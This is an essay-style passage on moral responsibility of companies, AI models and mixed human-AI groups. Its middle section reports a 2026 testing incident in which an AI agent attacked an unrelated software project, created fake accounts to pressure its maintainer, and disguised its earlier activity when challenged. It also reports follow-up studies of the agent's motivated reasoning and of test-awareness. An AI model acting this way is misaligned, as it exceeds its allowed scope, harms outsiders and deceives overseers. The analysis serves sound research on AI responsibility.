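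The developmental rationale is more interesting because it applies even to those who may not yet be fit for blame. Parents hold teenagers responsible for slightly more than they can yet handle, which helps them develop the capacities they lack. Pettit suggests we can do the same with groups. A ferry company that has to answer for its safety record may create the procedures it needs to answer well.

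Blaming a company in order to improve it works only if the company learns the right lesson. A blamed teenager can become a better liar, and a blamed company can hire a better public relations firm. The rationale therefore needs someone outside the company who can tell whether a safety procedure works or is only for show. It also makes sense only for a group that can improve in response to blame. List's licensing proposal avoids some of this difficulty by requiring the procedures before the company starts work, and so before its work has harmed anyone.

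### Can a company feel guilty?

When we blame people, we usually want them to feel guilty. Mark Stanley, the assistant bosun, admitted his failure to the inquiry, and KentOnline's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster* reported after his death that the disaster had haunted him and badly affected his health, work and family. A company can pay compensation, apologise and rewrite its standing orders, but it presumably has no experiences, so it can't deserve blame if deserving blame requires being able to feel guilt.

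Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess (2017) reply that a company's lack of feeling doesn't matter, because it can have the functional equivalent of attitudes such as guilt and indignation, meaning states that play the same role. Guilt makes a person acknowledge a wrong, try to repair it and avoid repeating it. A company could do all this through an honest review, payments to victims and new rules that outlast the bad publicity.

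In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), Stephanie Collins observes that we don't blame robots, however complicated they are, and argues that blameworthiness requires a capacity for moral self-awareness. But companies have conscious human beings as parts, and she argues that under certain conditions a member's awareness of what the company has done can be the company's own self-awareness. For example, if a director of a ferry company feels guilty about its unsafe ferries, that guilt might also be the company's.

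It is not obvious what this adds to saying that the director feels guilty about the company. *Zombies Incorporated* raises another problem with attributing too rich an inner life to companies. It argues that any agent with the same kind of psychology as a human is owed an important type of moral concern. We don't owe companies that concern, so they can't be agents of that kind. The paper compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but experience nothing. It still recommends including companies in our practices of praise and blame, partly as a useful bluff.

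Whether a company can be blamed depends largely on what blame is for. If blame is meant to make wrongdoers suffer inwardly, blaming a company is futile. If it is a demand that wrongdoers acknowledge the wrong, repair it and change, a company with the capacities Björnsson and Hess describe can meet it, and blaming that company involves no pretense. The second view seems closer to what we want from companies, since the ferry company's remorse would have been of little use to the bereaved families if it had kept its old standing orders.

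### What the members still answer for

Even if the company is to blame, some of its members may be too. List identifies three kinds of role through which they can share responsibility for what a group agent does:

| Role | On the ferry | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting: carrying out the group's actions | The captain and crew | The engineers who run a dangerous test |
| Authorising: approving or overseeing them | The directors | The executives who approve a release |
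| Designing: setting up how the group works | Whoever wrote the standing orders | The founders who devised the release process |

List holds members responsible to the extent that they play these roles knowingly and voluntarily. This is a little narrow, since the assistant bosun did not knowingly leave the doors open but was still at fault for missing his duty. But it explains why many employees have a good excuse. An engineer has done nothing wrong if she runs a test competently and has no way to know that another department has left the network open.

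Velasquez has long worried that blaming companies lets the guilty people inside them escape. This is a sensible warning about prosecutors, because a settlement with the company can be a convenient way to end a case. But it is mistaken about blame, and an argument he made with Bhargava shows why. If a harm doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame, then blaming the company doesn't reduce the blame left for its members. The company and the captain also did different things. The company ran ferries without proper safety orders, and the captain put to sea without checking the doors.

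The company's blame also doesn't pass automatically to everyone who works there. List cites Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if an organised group is responsible for failing to do something, it doesn't follow that any given member is. The group includes a method of making decisions as well as a set of people, and we have to look at what each person did within it.

Majority votes make it difficult to decide which members are to blame. Suppose a seven-member board votes six to one to release an unsafe model. The model would have been released without any one of the six votes, so if we blame people only for the difference they made, none of the six is to blame. List suggests a better criterion, which lawyers call the NESS test: a person contributed if her act was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any four votes in favour were sufficient, and each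 of the six votes is a necessary part of some such group of four, so all six members count as contributors.

A release committee that votes on each condition separately can end up releasing a model that every member wanted to keep back. Nobody has voted for the release, and each member may have judged the conditions honestly. The members can still answer for the procedure if they chose or kept it knowing that it could produce such a result. That is a failing, but a less serious one than knowingly releasing an unsafe model.

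## Whether an AI model can be a responsible agent by itself

A company can be to blame for a harm even though it has no brain and presumably no feelings, so being non-human doesn't by itself exempt an AI model from blame. List builds his 2021 argument on this point. Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents, he argues, and an agent is fit to be held responsible, whatever it is made of, if it can tell right from wrong and act accordingly, find out the relevant facts, and control its choices. If some companies have these capacities, an AI system could in principle have them too.

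The comparison between AI systems and group agents is older than List's paper, as he acknowledges. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, observed in 1992 that corporations can be criminally liable although they aren't human beings either. Laukyte's *Artificial agents among us* (2017) applied List and Pettit's conditions for group responsibility to artificial agents one by one. List adds that a group agent is a sort of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics, which would make a company that deserves blame an existing example of a blameworthy AI.

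List doesn't require a responsible agent to be conscious. He thinks consciousness matters for whether we owe an agent anything for its own sake. So there could be machines that we can rightly blame but cannot wrong. This will seem odd to anyone who thinks blame should hurt the one blamed, but blaming a company is odd in the same way.

### Is a language model an agent at all?

The comparison works only if AI systems are agents. For List, a system is an agent only if it really has states that work as beliefs and goals. Successful prediction, which is Dennett's test, is evidence that a system has such states but doesn't settle the question. Today's models supply plenty of such evidence. In long security tests, they look for a way in, give up on routes that fail and try others, which is hard to explain without mentioning their goals.

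Some philosophers would still deny that an AI model can be a responsible agent by itself. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the enactivist view that agency depends on how living things are organised. On this view, an agent must set its own boundaries, have standards that come from what it needs to go on existing, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros concluded in 2025 that large language models do not meet these conditions. Velasquez raises a different objection, that only a conscious mind literally has intentions. He holds that when we ascribe intentions to anything else, we are speaking as if it had such a mind.

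Both objections count against companies about as much as against models. A company has no conscious mind, and lawyers draw its boundaries, though it may come closer than a model to having needs of its own because it has to stay solvent. Someone who finds these objections convincing should probably deny that either groups or AI systems are agents, and List's comparison between them would still hold.

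### An agent with no members

Bhargava and Velasquez object to comparing AI systems with corporations, because a corporation is made up of agents and can act only through them, while an AI system is not made up of agents and can act without them. They imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The system goes on turning down the same applicants. But if all the members of a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, they would start removing its racist policies, and the organisation would change.

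They argue that, because of this difference, the usual reasons for blaming companies do not apply to machines. Blaming a company may lead its shareholders to supervise its managers, but a model contains no shareholders. The usual objection to blaming companies, that innocent employees such as cleaners might lose their jobs, does not apply either, because a model contains no employees.

This is a good argument against applying the practical case for blaming companies to AI. It is weaker against List's view, which relies on the conditions for being fit to be held responsible rather than on the benefits of blaming. In one way it even helps the case for blaming machines. Bhargava and Velasquez think we should nearly always excuse a company because its members force it to act as they direct, and they accept that a model has no such excuse. They conclude that it may be easier to argue for AI responsibility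 directly than by analogy with companies, but they leave open whether the direct argument would succeed.

The lack of members is a bigger problem for moral judgment, which a company can get from its staff. When a compliance officer objects to a dangerous test, she draws on a moral education that the company didn't have to provide. An AI model has no members who could do this. List replies that a machine would simply need a different mechanism for responding to moral reasons.

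That reply is correct, but it leaves us without the best evidence we have in the corporate case. We know that people can understand moral reasons, so when objections from people in a company can change what it does, we have grounds for thinking that the company can respond to such reasons. With a model, we first have to find out whether it has any mechanism for responding to moral reasons.

Laukyte also finds moral judgment the hardest condition for a machine to meet. She suggests that robots could learn by observing people who behave well, and that we could then interpret the robots' behaviour as if they were reasoning about it. This seems too generous. A self-driving car that has copied careful drivers will slow down near a school, but it may be unable to recognise a new reason to slow down elsewhere. Laukyte admits that such a robot might not understand what is right about the behaviour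 it copies, and moral judgment requires that understanding.

### Makers, parents and brainwashers

List argues that a model's actions aren't simply those of its developers, because what causes an agent's attitudes is different from what constitutes them. A company's members constitute its attitudes, so List needed the impossibility theorem to separate its views from theirs. Developers influence a model's attitudes through training but don't constitute them. Once the model is running, it can form a new belief about a network, for example, without anyone at the company being involved. List therefore thinks he needs no theorem to show that the model is a separate agent.

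He compares developers to parents. Parents do a lot to shape their children, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. Similarly, a designer isn't automatically responsible for a model's conduct just because they helped shape its character.

The comparison depends largely on the child being an adult. We often hold parents responsible for what a four-year-old does, because the four-year-old isn't yet fit for blame. The comparison shows that an agent with a maker can be responsible, but not whether a given model is more like the adult or the four-year-old. It also somewhat understates developers' control, since they can train several versions of a model and keep the one they find most useful, which parents can't do with a child.

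Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a robot's origins would rule out blame even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it acquired its values. Suppose one woman becomes devoted to a cause after years of thought, and a brainwasher implants the same devotion in another woman overnight. The two may reason equally well and have equal self-control, but the second isn't autonomous in the way responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä think that every robot is in the second woman's position because it is engineered, and therefore can't be even partly responsible.

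However, nobody chooses her own starting values. Brainwashing seems wrong because it bypasses a person's ability to assess the values she is given. A small child has no such ability to bypass yet, and neither does a model early in its training. Later training is more troubling because the model can by then assess reasons to some degree, and the training changes it whether or not it finds the reasons for the change good.

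The word "engineering" also suggests that someone produced the trait on purpose, which doesn't fit the biased reasoning behind the 2026 intrusions. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the bias and could not identify a single root cause. So there is no brainwasher to blame instead of the model. But a trait that arises in training by accident is hardly more the model's own than one that an engineer selected. This seems a good reason to blame a model less, but not a decisive reason to excuse it entirely, unless we would also excuse everyone who had a bad upbringing.

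Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, accepts that states and companies can be moral agents but denies that existing machines are. Her example of a machine that is autonomous only in a weak sense is the Phalanx, a naval weapon system that can find, track and fire on a target without human help but can't reflect. A moral agent needs what she calls reflexive autonomy. To have it, a machine would have to evaluate and revise the code that guides it, and act for reasons of its own. Organisations have this kind of autonomy because they can review what they did and rewrite their rules. Erskine leaves open whether a machine could ever have it.

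Taken literally, this is too demanding, because no person can rewire her own brain. Erskine herself points out that we count human beings as moral agents despite their limited rationality and independence. People can change their plans and, more slowly, their habits when they see a reason to. A 2026 model can change its plan mid-task, but its training is mostly finished before the task begins, so by default it learns nothing lasting from the task. A ferry company that nearly loses a ship, by contrast, can at least issue new standing orders.

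### Teaching a model right from wrong

Whether any existing model has moral judgment is partly an empirical question. List describes two ways developers can try to instil it. They can write moral rules into the system, which makes it easier to verify in advance that it will comply, but nobody has managed to write morality down as a complete set of rules. Or they can train the system on many examples of good decisions and let it extrapolate, which may come closer to human judgment but is harder to check in advance. A self-driving car needs some judgment of its own, because no list of instructions could cover every situation in which it might have to choose between hitting a child and damaging a parked car.

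Anthropic has since added training on the reasons behind the rules, which List's account leaves out. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its general-access models. The constitution replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, although it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. If conversability means being open to reasons, this looks like the right kind of training for it, because an agent that knows why a rule exists has a chance of recognising a new case that falls under it.

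The same document tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment when the two conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A moral agent can defer in this way, as a junior doctor does to a consultant. But the instruction suggests that Anthropic is not yet sure how good Claude's judgment is.

Learning to explain moral reasons is also different from learning to act on them. A model trained on a great deal of writing about ethics could answer questions about harm very well and still ignore harm while it is working. In the summer of 2026, a British government body had an unplanned chance to find out whether this happens.

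### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute gave the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs.

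In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Fourie notes that when someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Any agent pursuing a task has a reason to hide whatever might get it stopped, whether or not it thinks it is doing wrong, so this may not be a sign of a guilty conscience, as we would take it to be in a person.

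The model seemed to have an excuse, because it called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it had good grounds for believing they were, it failed the knowledge condition through no fault of its own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this excuse by replaying the incident.

During a long task, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. In some runs with each altered summary, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the responses so that nothing reached the outside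 world. In other runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

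Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, frequently went ahead in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the others.

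### A missing capacity or an unused one?

We ordinarily blame people who know that an act is wrong and do it anyway, so a gap between what an agent says and what it does is not by itself an excuse. We could read the replay as showing that Mythos 5 has the capacity for moral judgment and failed to use it.

A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. The model gave the right answer when asked, and it usually stopped when the summary told it to, so it was able to stop. Its mistake also doesn't seem to have come from a lack of ability. When the researchers asked each model whether the maintainer was real, they looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI,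 although human programmers routinely use such assistants. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". In a person we would call it self-deception, which we don't usually accept as an excuse.

The other reading is that answering questions about harm and avoiding harm are separate skills, and that training gave the model the first without reliably giving it the second. The researchers raise this possibility themselves when they suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the model didn't override its moral judgment during the attack, because that judgment played no part in what it was doing. Its written reasoning gives this some support. Among the runs in which models attacked, the share that contained any explicit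 thought about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. (The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning is its own testimony, and they have no independent way to verify it.)

To choose between these readings, we need some idea of what it means to have a capacity without using it. A pianist who plays badly tonight can still play the piano, because she plays well on other nights. Likewise, an agent can respond to moral reasons only if such reasons change what it does in a reasonable range of cases. The replay comes close to testing this directly. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger and stronger reasons to think it was about to hurt someone, the rate of attack stayed the same, but an explicit prohibition changed it a great deal.

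The natural conclusion is that, during this kind of task, Mythos 5 could follow an order but could not respond to the fact that a stranger would be harmed. It resembles the company that drops a plan only when its lawyers estimate the fine. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the researchers added the prohibition on top of the other 16 changes, and the prohibition may have worked by drawing the model's attention to those changes. Still, the evidence favours the view that the model lacked the capacity to respond, rather than that it had the capacity and didn't use it, at least for this model and this kind of work. Mythos 5 may well respond to moral reasons elsewhere, for instance when a user asks it for advice.

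That conclusion may not hold for other models. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

The reasons the models gave for holding back are more informative than the rates. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 deserves little credit for its perfect record. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, as we would expect of an agent with moral judgment.

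The later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and we can't yet tell how far their good behavior depended on thinking they were being watched. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, so we can be more confident about its bad record than about its successors' good ones. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought there was nobody to harm.

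Even if a later model met the conditions, Bhargava and Velasquez would still question what blaming it amounts to. They ask whether we should punish a self-driving car that kills someone by giving it a computer virus. That would be pointless, but blame can also be a demand that a wrongdoer acknowledge the wrong, repair it and change. A model can acknowledge a wrong, since Mythos 5 readily agreed, when asked, that such an attack would do harm. It is much less able to change itself. Mythos 5.1 behaved far better in the simulated challenges, but Mythos 5 did not bring about that improvement, whatever its cause. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models over time, and hypothesizes that this is due to training updates. Anyone who wants a model to change therefore has to address that demand to the developer.

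## Whether a developer and its model form one responsible agent

Whether a developer and its model should be treated as a single wrongdoer depends on how they are working together when the harm happens. They can seem like one because only the developer can act on a demand that the model change. But the same model might review code inside the company that made it, answer a stranger's questions and run on a criminal's laptop, and its relation to the developer is unlikely to be the same each time.

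### Four relations between a model and a company

The simplest possibility is that the model is a tool. This is true only if people choose its purpose and direct it closely enough that its behaviour carries out their decision. A tool can still be an agent. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler finds it natural to call current AI systems agents, but thinks that people use them as instruments rather than collaborate with them. A shepherd uses a dog in much the same way, and if she sends it into a neighbour's flock, she is to blame.

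Alternatively, the model may be part of the company's mind. The idea comes from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with memory loss who keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024) explain in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* that if treating the notebook's contents as Otto's beliefs explains his behaviour as well as memories in his brain would, then there is as much reason to count the notebook as part of his mind as there is to count his brain. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) applies this reasoning to corporations, arguing that the law must sometimes treat a corporation as if it "knows" what is stored on its servers and "intends" what its automated systems decide.

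For a model to be part of a company's mind, the company has to rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook, so that the rest of the company can use what the model registers when acting. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, add that the device can't be autonomous. They distinguish an agent extended by a device from a collective of two agents. A taxi driver who can't find her way without a navigation app is an extended agent. A delivery robot works by itself, so it doesn't extend anyone. By that standard, a search system that finds old test reports for a safety team could be part of a company's mind, but an AI agent that spends a day and a half deciding for itself how to break into other people's computers could not.

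A model that runs as an AI agent could also be a member of the company, as an employee is. The company would then be a mixed group, a group agent with both people and AI agents as members. To be a member, the AI agent must have beliefs and goals of its own, and the company's decision structure must give it a part in forming or carrying out decisions. Suppose the release committee gives its third seat to an AI agent, whose vote on whether a new model passed its tests counts as much as anyone else's. The other members can outvote it, which distinguishes it from a tool such as a notebook.

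Finally, the model may be a separate agent that the company merely made. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives three conditions for this kind of independence: intentional agency, the capacity to choose between alternative possibilities, and control over the resulting actions. It argues that companies and AI systems can both meet these conditions, which are necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. To be separate, the model must also have no role in the company's decisions at the time, because otherwise it would be a member of the company with free will, like any employee.

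A developer and its model form one agent only if the model is a member of the company or part of its extended mind, and in both cases that agent is the company. There is no further party, made up of Anthropic and Claude, that could share the blame with Anthropic. Such a party would need its own decision structure that could bind both of them, as a joint venture has, and developers don't seem to have built one.

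### What a company knows through its models

If models can be part of a company's mind, a company might know a great many things that nobody in it has ever thought about. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure this. Each method the company has for establishing a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *T* is the time the method is expected to take, *τ* is a reference time that suits the context, and *e* is the chance that the method goes wrong. Perrier calculates *e* from the error rates for retrieving the information (*r*), generating an answer from it (*g*) and verifying that answer (*v*). If these errors are independent, 1 − *e* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*). The company's score for a fact is the score of its best method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which depends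 on the stakes or the legal standard.

Suppose the reference time is one hour, and a model can search the company's logs in a minute with error rates of 5%, 10% and 2%. The model's search scores about 0.82. An employee who would make no mistakes but would need 160 hours to read the same logs scores about 0.006. If the threshold is 0.8, the company starts to count as knowing what is in its logs on the day it installs the search system.

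This seems a better measure of what a company could easily find out than of what it believes. If nobody runs the search, the company will go on acting as if the log entry did not exist, and a company hardly believes something that guides none of its actions. But List's knowledge condition for responsibility requires only reasonable access to the information, and a high score is good evidence of that access. Perrier similarly argues that boards of directors have a weaker claim to ignorance of a fact that a search could reliably find in milliseconds than of one that would take archivists months.

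### Storrs-Fox's argument about mixed groups

The most developed case for blaming a company that has AI members comes from Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, an essay from 2024. He starts with a scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing the risk. Many people were involved, and each may have been only slightly culpable, so he thinks that only the British state was fully culpable for the harm. He then imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors, and asks whether we could still blame the company. His argument runs as follows:

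1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. (We may be annoyed with a dog that dirties the carpet, but we don't think it is guilty.)
2. AI agents, at least for now, lack this grasp.
3. A company made up of people can have it through its members, and a mixed group can still get it from the people who remain.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that act.
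5. A mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.
6. So a mixed group is culpable for an act only if people are in the right places.

A future Boeing might employ thousands of conscientious people, all in sales and catering, while AI agents build and inspect the planes. If a plane left the factory with loose bolts, the company would have plenty of moral understanding through these employees, but none of it could have affected the bolts. Storrs-Fox concludes that groups of humans and AI agents may often not be culpable for what they do, however bad it is.

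To be blamed for an act, an agent plausibly needs moral understanding that could have influenced it. We don't blame a sleepwalker for what she does in her sleep, even if she is thoughtful when awake. But a company usually has an earlier choice to answer for. If Boeing's directors decided to remove every person from inspection, they could have considered what might happen to passengers, and the company is to blame for that decision if it was reckless. The company can therefore still be blamed for something, although recklessness in setting up a factory is often less serious than knowingly selling an unsafe plane. This reasoning also depends on people having made the earlier choice. If an AI manager removed the inspectors, we would have to look further back for a person who allowed AI managers to make such decisions.

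The claim that AI agents lack moral grasp may not stay true. In simulated hacking tasks, some of Anthropic's later models refrained from attacking mostly because they reasoned that an attack would do harm. If that reasoning is genuine and reliable, an AI inspector could supply some of the moral grasp itself. A less autonomous system could instead help others respond to moral reasons they would otherwise miss. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and therefore often doesn't notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions lets him notice and respond. A system that warns a safety team about likely victims could help a company in the same way.

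Another of their characters, Reko, shows how this can go wrong. He gets an app to plan his day, and it gradually takes over until he no longer makes his own choices. A manager who approves everything an AI agent recommends is in Reko's position, because her moral grasp has little effect on the decisions made in her name.

The essay leaves open exactly which roles people must fill. A reasonable minimum is that someone who understands what is at stake can find out about the act in time and has the power to stop it. She doesn't have to approve every step. For example, a hospital's chief surgeon can learn that a colleague is operating drunk and take him out of the theatre, even though she doesn't watch every operation. Storrs-Fox returned to the topic in a July 2025 talk, "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", and lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review.

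### Why not blame the human members as a group?

Storrs-Fox argues that in many groups of people and AI agents, the people don't form a group agent of their own. In those cases, if the AI agents can't be blamed, we can't simply leave them out and blame the people as a separate group agent. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, aren't a group agent, because they have no goals or actions of their own as a group and coordinate only as part of the whole company. If AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, the left-handed employees still wouldn't be one.

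This is convincing for a company in which AI agents link most of the people together, but smaller, well-organised human groups within it could still be group agents. A board of directors, for example, has its own meetings, votes and minutes, and could be a group agent even if AI agents did all the work below it. We can blame the board for what it decided, but it may have known nothing about the loose bolts. If the factory's sale of the plane was anyone's act, it was the company's rather than the board's.

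Storrs-Fox also thinks that mixed groups can close responsibility gaps, because the group can answer for what an AI agent does as its member. He therefore suggests that we often have reason to require AI agents to act only as members of such groups, as far as possible. By his own argument, however, membership isn't enough. A company could enrol ten thousand AI agents as members under one supervisor who reads a weekly summary. Every agent would then act as a member of an organisation, but most of their acts would be finished before anyone with moral understanding learned of them.

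### Hakli and Mäkelä's objection

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots aren't even partly responsible, and that people and machines can't form a responsible agent together. Storrs-Fox can accept the first claim, because he blames the group and assigns no share to its AI members, but the second conflicts with his view. In Aarhus University's *Robots in Groups*, the philosopher and lawyer Kamil Mamak writes that, on Hakli and Mäkelä's view, a system can't be responsible "if every element of the system could not be a moral agent".

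This wording could mean that a group can't be responsible if none of its members is a moral agent, which is plausible but doesn't affect a group that includes people. It could also mean that every member has to be a moral agent. That would rule out mixed groups, but it seems too strong, since a school council is still answerable for its decisions when it gives one vote to a seven-year-old.

In an earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue more generally that even groups of people can't fairly bear responsibility in their own right. They reason that the members choose the group's purpose and how it makes decisions, and that the group can act only through the members' intentional actions, so the ultimate responsibility lies with the individual members.

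AI members weaken this argument, because it assumes that some person intentionally carried out each part of what the group did. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves point out that robots, unlike human groups, become able to act without continuous human control. If an AI agent carries out a mixed group's decision, there may be no person behind that part of the act who could be responsible for it. In that case, the argument doesn't show that individuals are responsible instead of the group.

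They could answer that nobody is responsible in such a case, because engineers designed the AI members, and engineered agents lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. But founders design companies too, and most people who blame companies don't think being designed excuses them. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan 2023) describes four responsible organised groups that pose problems for existing versions of the view that an agent needs the right kind of history to be responsible.

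### Can an AI agent hold a post?

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, raises a different difficulty, arguing that robots can't properly occupy institutional roles. A police officer's role, for example, includes the right to arrest people and the duty not to abuse it. Miller argues that robots can't have such rights and duties because they aren't moral agents. A manager has authority over an employee, but perhaps only causal control over a robot. Miller concludes that robots are, or ought to be, instruments that people keep under tight control.

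The mention of tight control no longer describes AI agents in 2026, which work for many hours with nobody approving their steps, but it may still be good advice. Miller's own distinctions also leave more room for AI members than his conclusion suggests. He separates institutional roles, which carry moral rights and duties, from merely organisational ones, in which a person can succeed or fail at a task. An AI agent that reviews code seems able to fill an organisational role, and that could be enough for its judgments to become part of how a company decides. The company would need more than that to rely on the agent for moral judgment, as Miller and Storrs-Fox agree.

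### Does it matter, if we can blame the company anyway?

Perhaps we can skip these questions and blame the company. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) comes close to this. It treats institutions as moral agents because of the people in them, assumes that AI systems can't be morally responsible, and mentions human-AI teams only as a possible later addition. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a legal theory, Systems Intentionality, according to which a company's state of mind lies in its policies and practices. On that theory, a company that repeatedly releases agents without testing them has shown what it is willing to risk, even if no employee foresaw a particular harm.

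For many harms, it is enough to blame the company for selling a dangerous agent, whether or not the agent belonged to any group. But anyone who blames the company still has to say which acts were the company's and what it knew. If an AI agent in a company's accounts department files a false tax return, the company has filed a false return, but it hasn't if a customer uses the same model to forge one. The model may have done exactly the same thing in both cases, so the difference has to come from its role in the company.

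### Five kinds of deployment

We can ask about five things to judge whether a developer and its model act as one responsible agent. Shared information, shared goals and a common decision structure are signs that they form one agent. Whether we can blame that agent for an act depends on its control over the act and on whether its moral judgment could influence the act. The table gives typical answers, although the details of a deployment can change them.

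| | Shared information | Shared goals | Common decision structure | Control over the act | Moral judgment able to reach it | One responsible agent with the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's internal coding agents | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | If reviewers look for possible harm | Usually |
| A hosted model the developer monitors | Partly | Partly | Weak | Yes | In cases that reach a person | Usually not |
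| A model inside another firm's product | Little | Mostly the deployer's | The deployer's | Limited | Mainly through the deployer's staff | No, but perhaps with the deployer |
| Openly released weights | No | No | No | None after release | Only before release | No |
| An agent with no identifiable owner | No | No | No | None | No | No |

Internal coding agents are the best candidates for forming one responsible agent with their developer. They read the same code and instructions as the engineers, they work on the company's own projects, and the company has rules for deciding which changes to accept. When a reviewer rejects a coding agent's proposed change, the company has settled a disagreement between its members. A program that only completes an engineer's half-written line is better described as a tool.

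Whether moral judgment shapes the agents' work depends on what the human reviewers do. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that people were involved in most of the work, but weaker evidence that they were exercising moral judgment, because an engineer can steer an agent towards faster code without considering whom the code might hurt. The figure also counts changes without weighing their importance. If the other 12% were spelling corrections, there would be little to worry about, but one unsupervised change to a safety filter could matter more than a thousand of those.

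A hosted model runs on the developer's computers while customers give it tasks. Suppose the developer scans conversations automatically and sends suspicious ones to its staff. The developer has control because it can cut a customer off. But the model works towards the customer's goals within the developer's limits, and most of the information it receives never affects anything else the developer does.

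A call-centre employee also spends the day on customers' problems and is certainly part of the company, but a good call centre lets the employee pass a hard case to a supervisor, whose answer then commits the company. If a hosted model could do the same, and the supervisor had time to think, the case for calling the model a member would be much stronger. A developer that relies only on automatic scanning is more like a landlord with security cameras, responsible for how well it watches and for what it does when it sees something.

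**A model inside another firm's product** may belong to a group agent, but usually not to the developer's. In one of Diamantis's examples, a lender's automated platform approves mortgages in a way that disadvantages one race. If the platform uses a model from an AI company, the lender chooses the goal, sees the applications and turns the model's output into decisions. Any extended mind is therefore the lender's. If the model is a member of a group agent, that agent is likewise the lender, much as a nurse belongs to the hospital where she works and not to the college that trained her.

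The developer can still be to blame for its own part. If it knew that the model was biased and told the lender otherwise, it did something wrong before the lender turned anyone down. But the developer and the lender would then be two separate wrongdoers who contributed to one harm, because a supply contract doesn't give them a shared mind.

**Openly released weights** are the files that store what a model has learned. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, and usually alter it, without telling the developer. The developer then does not know what a given copy is doing and cannot stop it, so the copy is at most a separate agent that the developer made, and often just somebody else's tool. But the release was entirely the developer's act. Its staff could consider the likely harms beforehand, and had more reason to do so because they could not take the files back.

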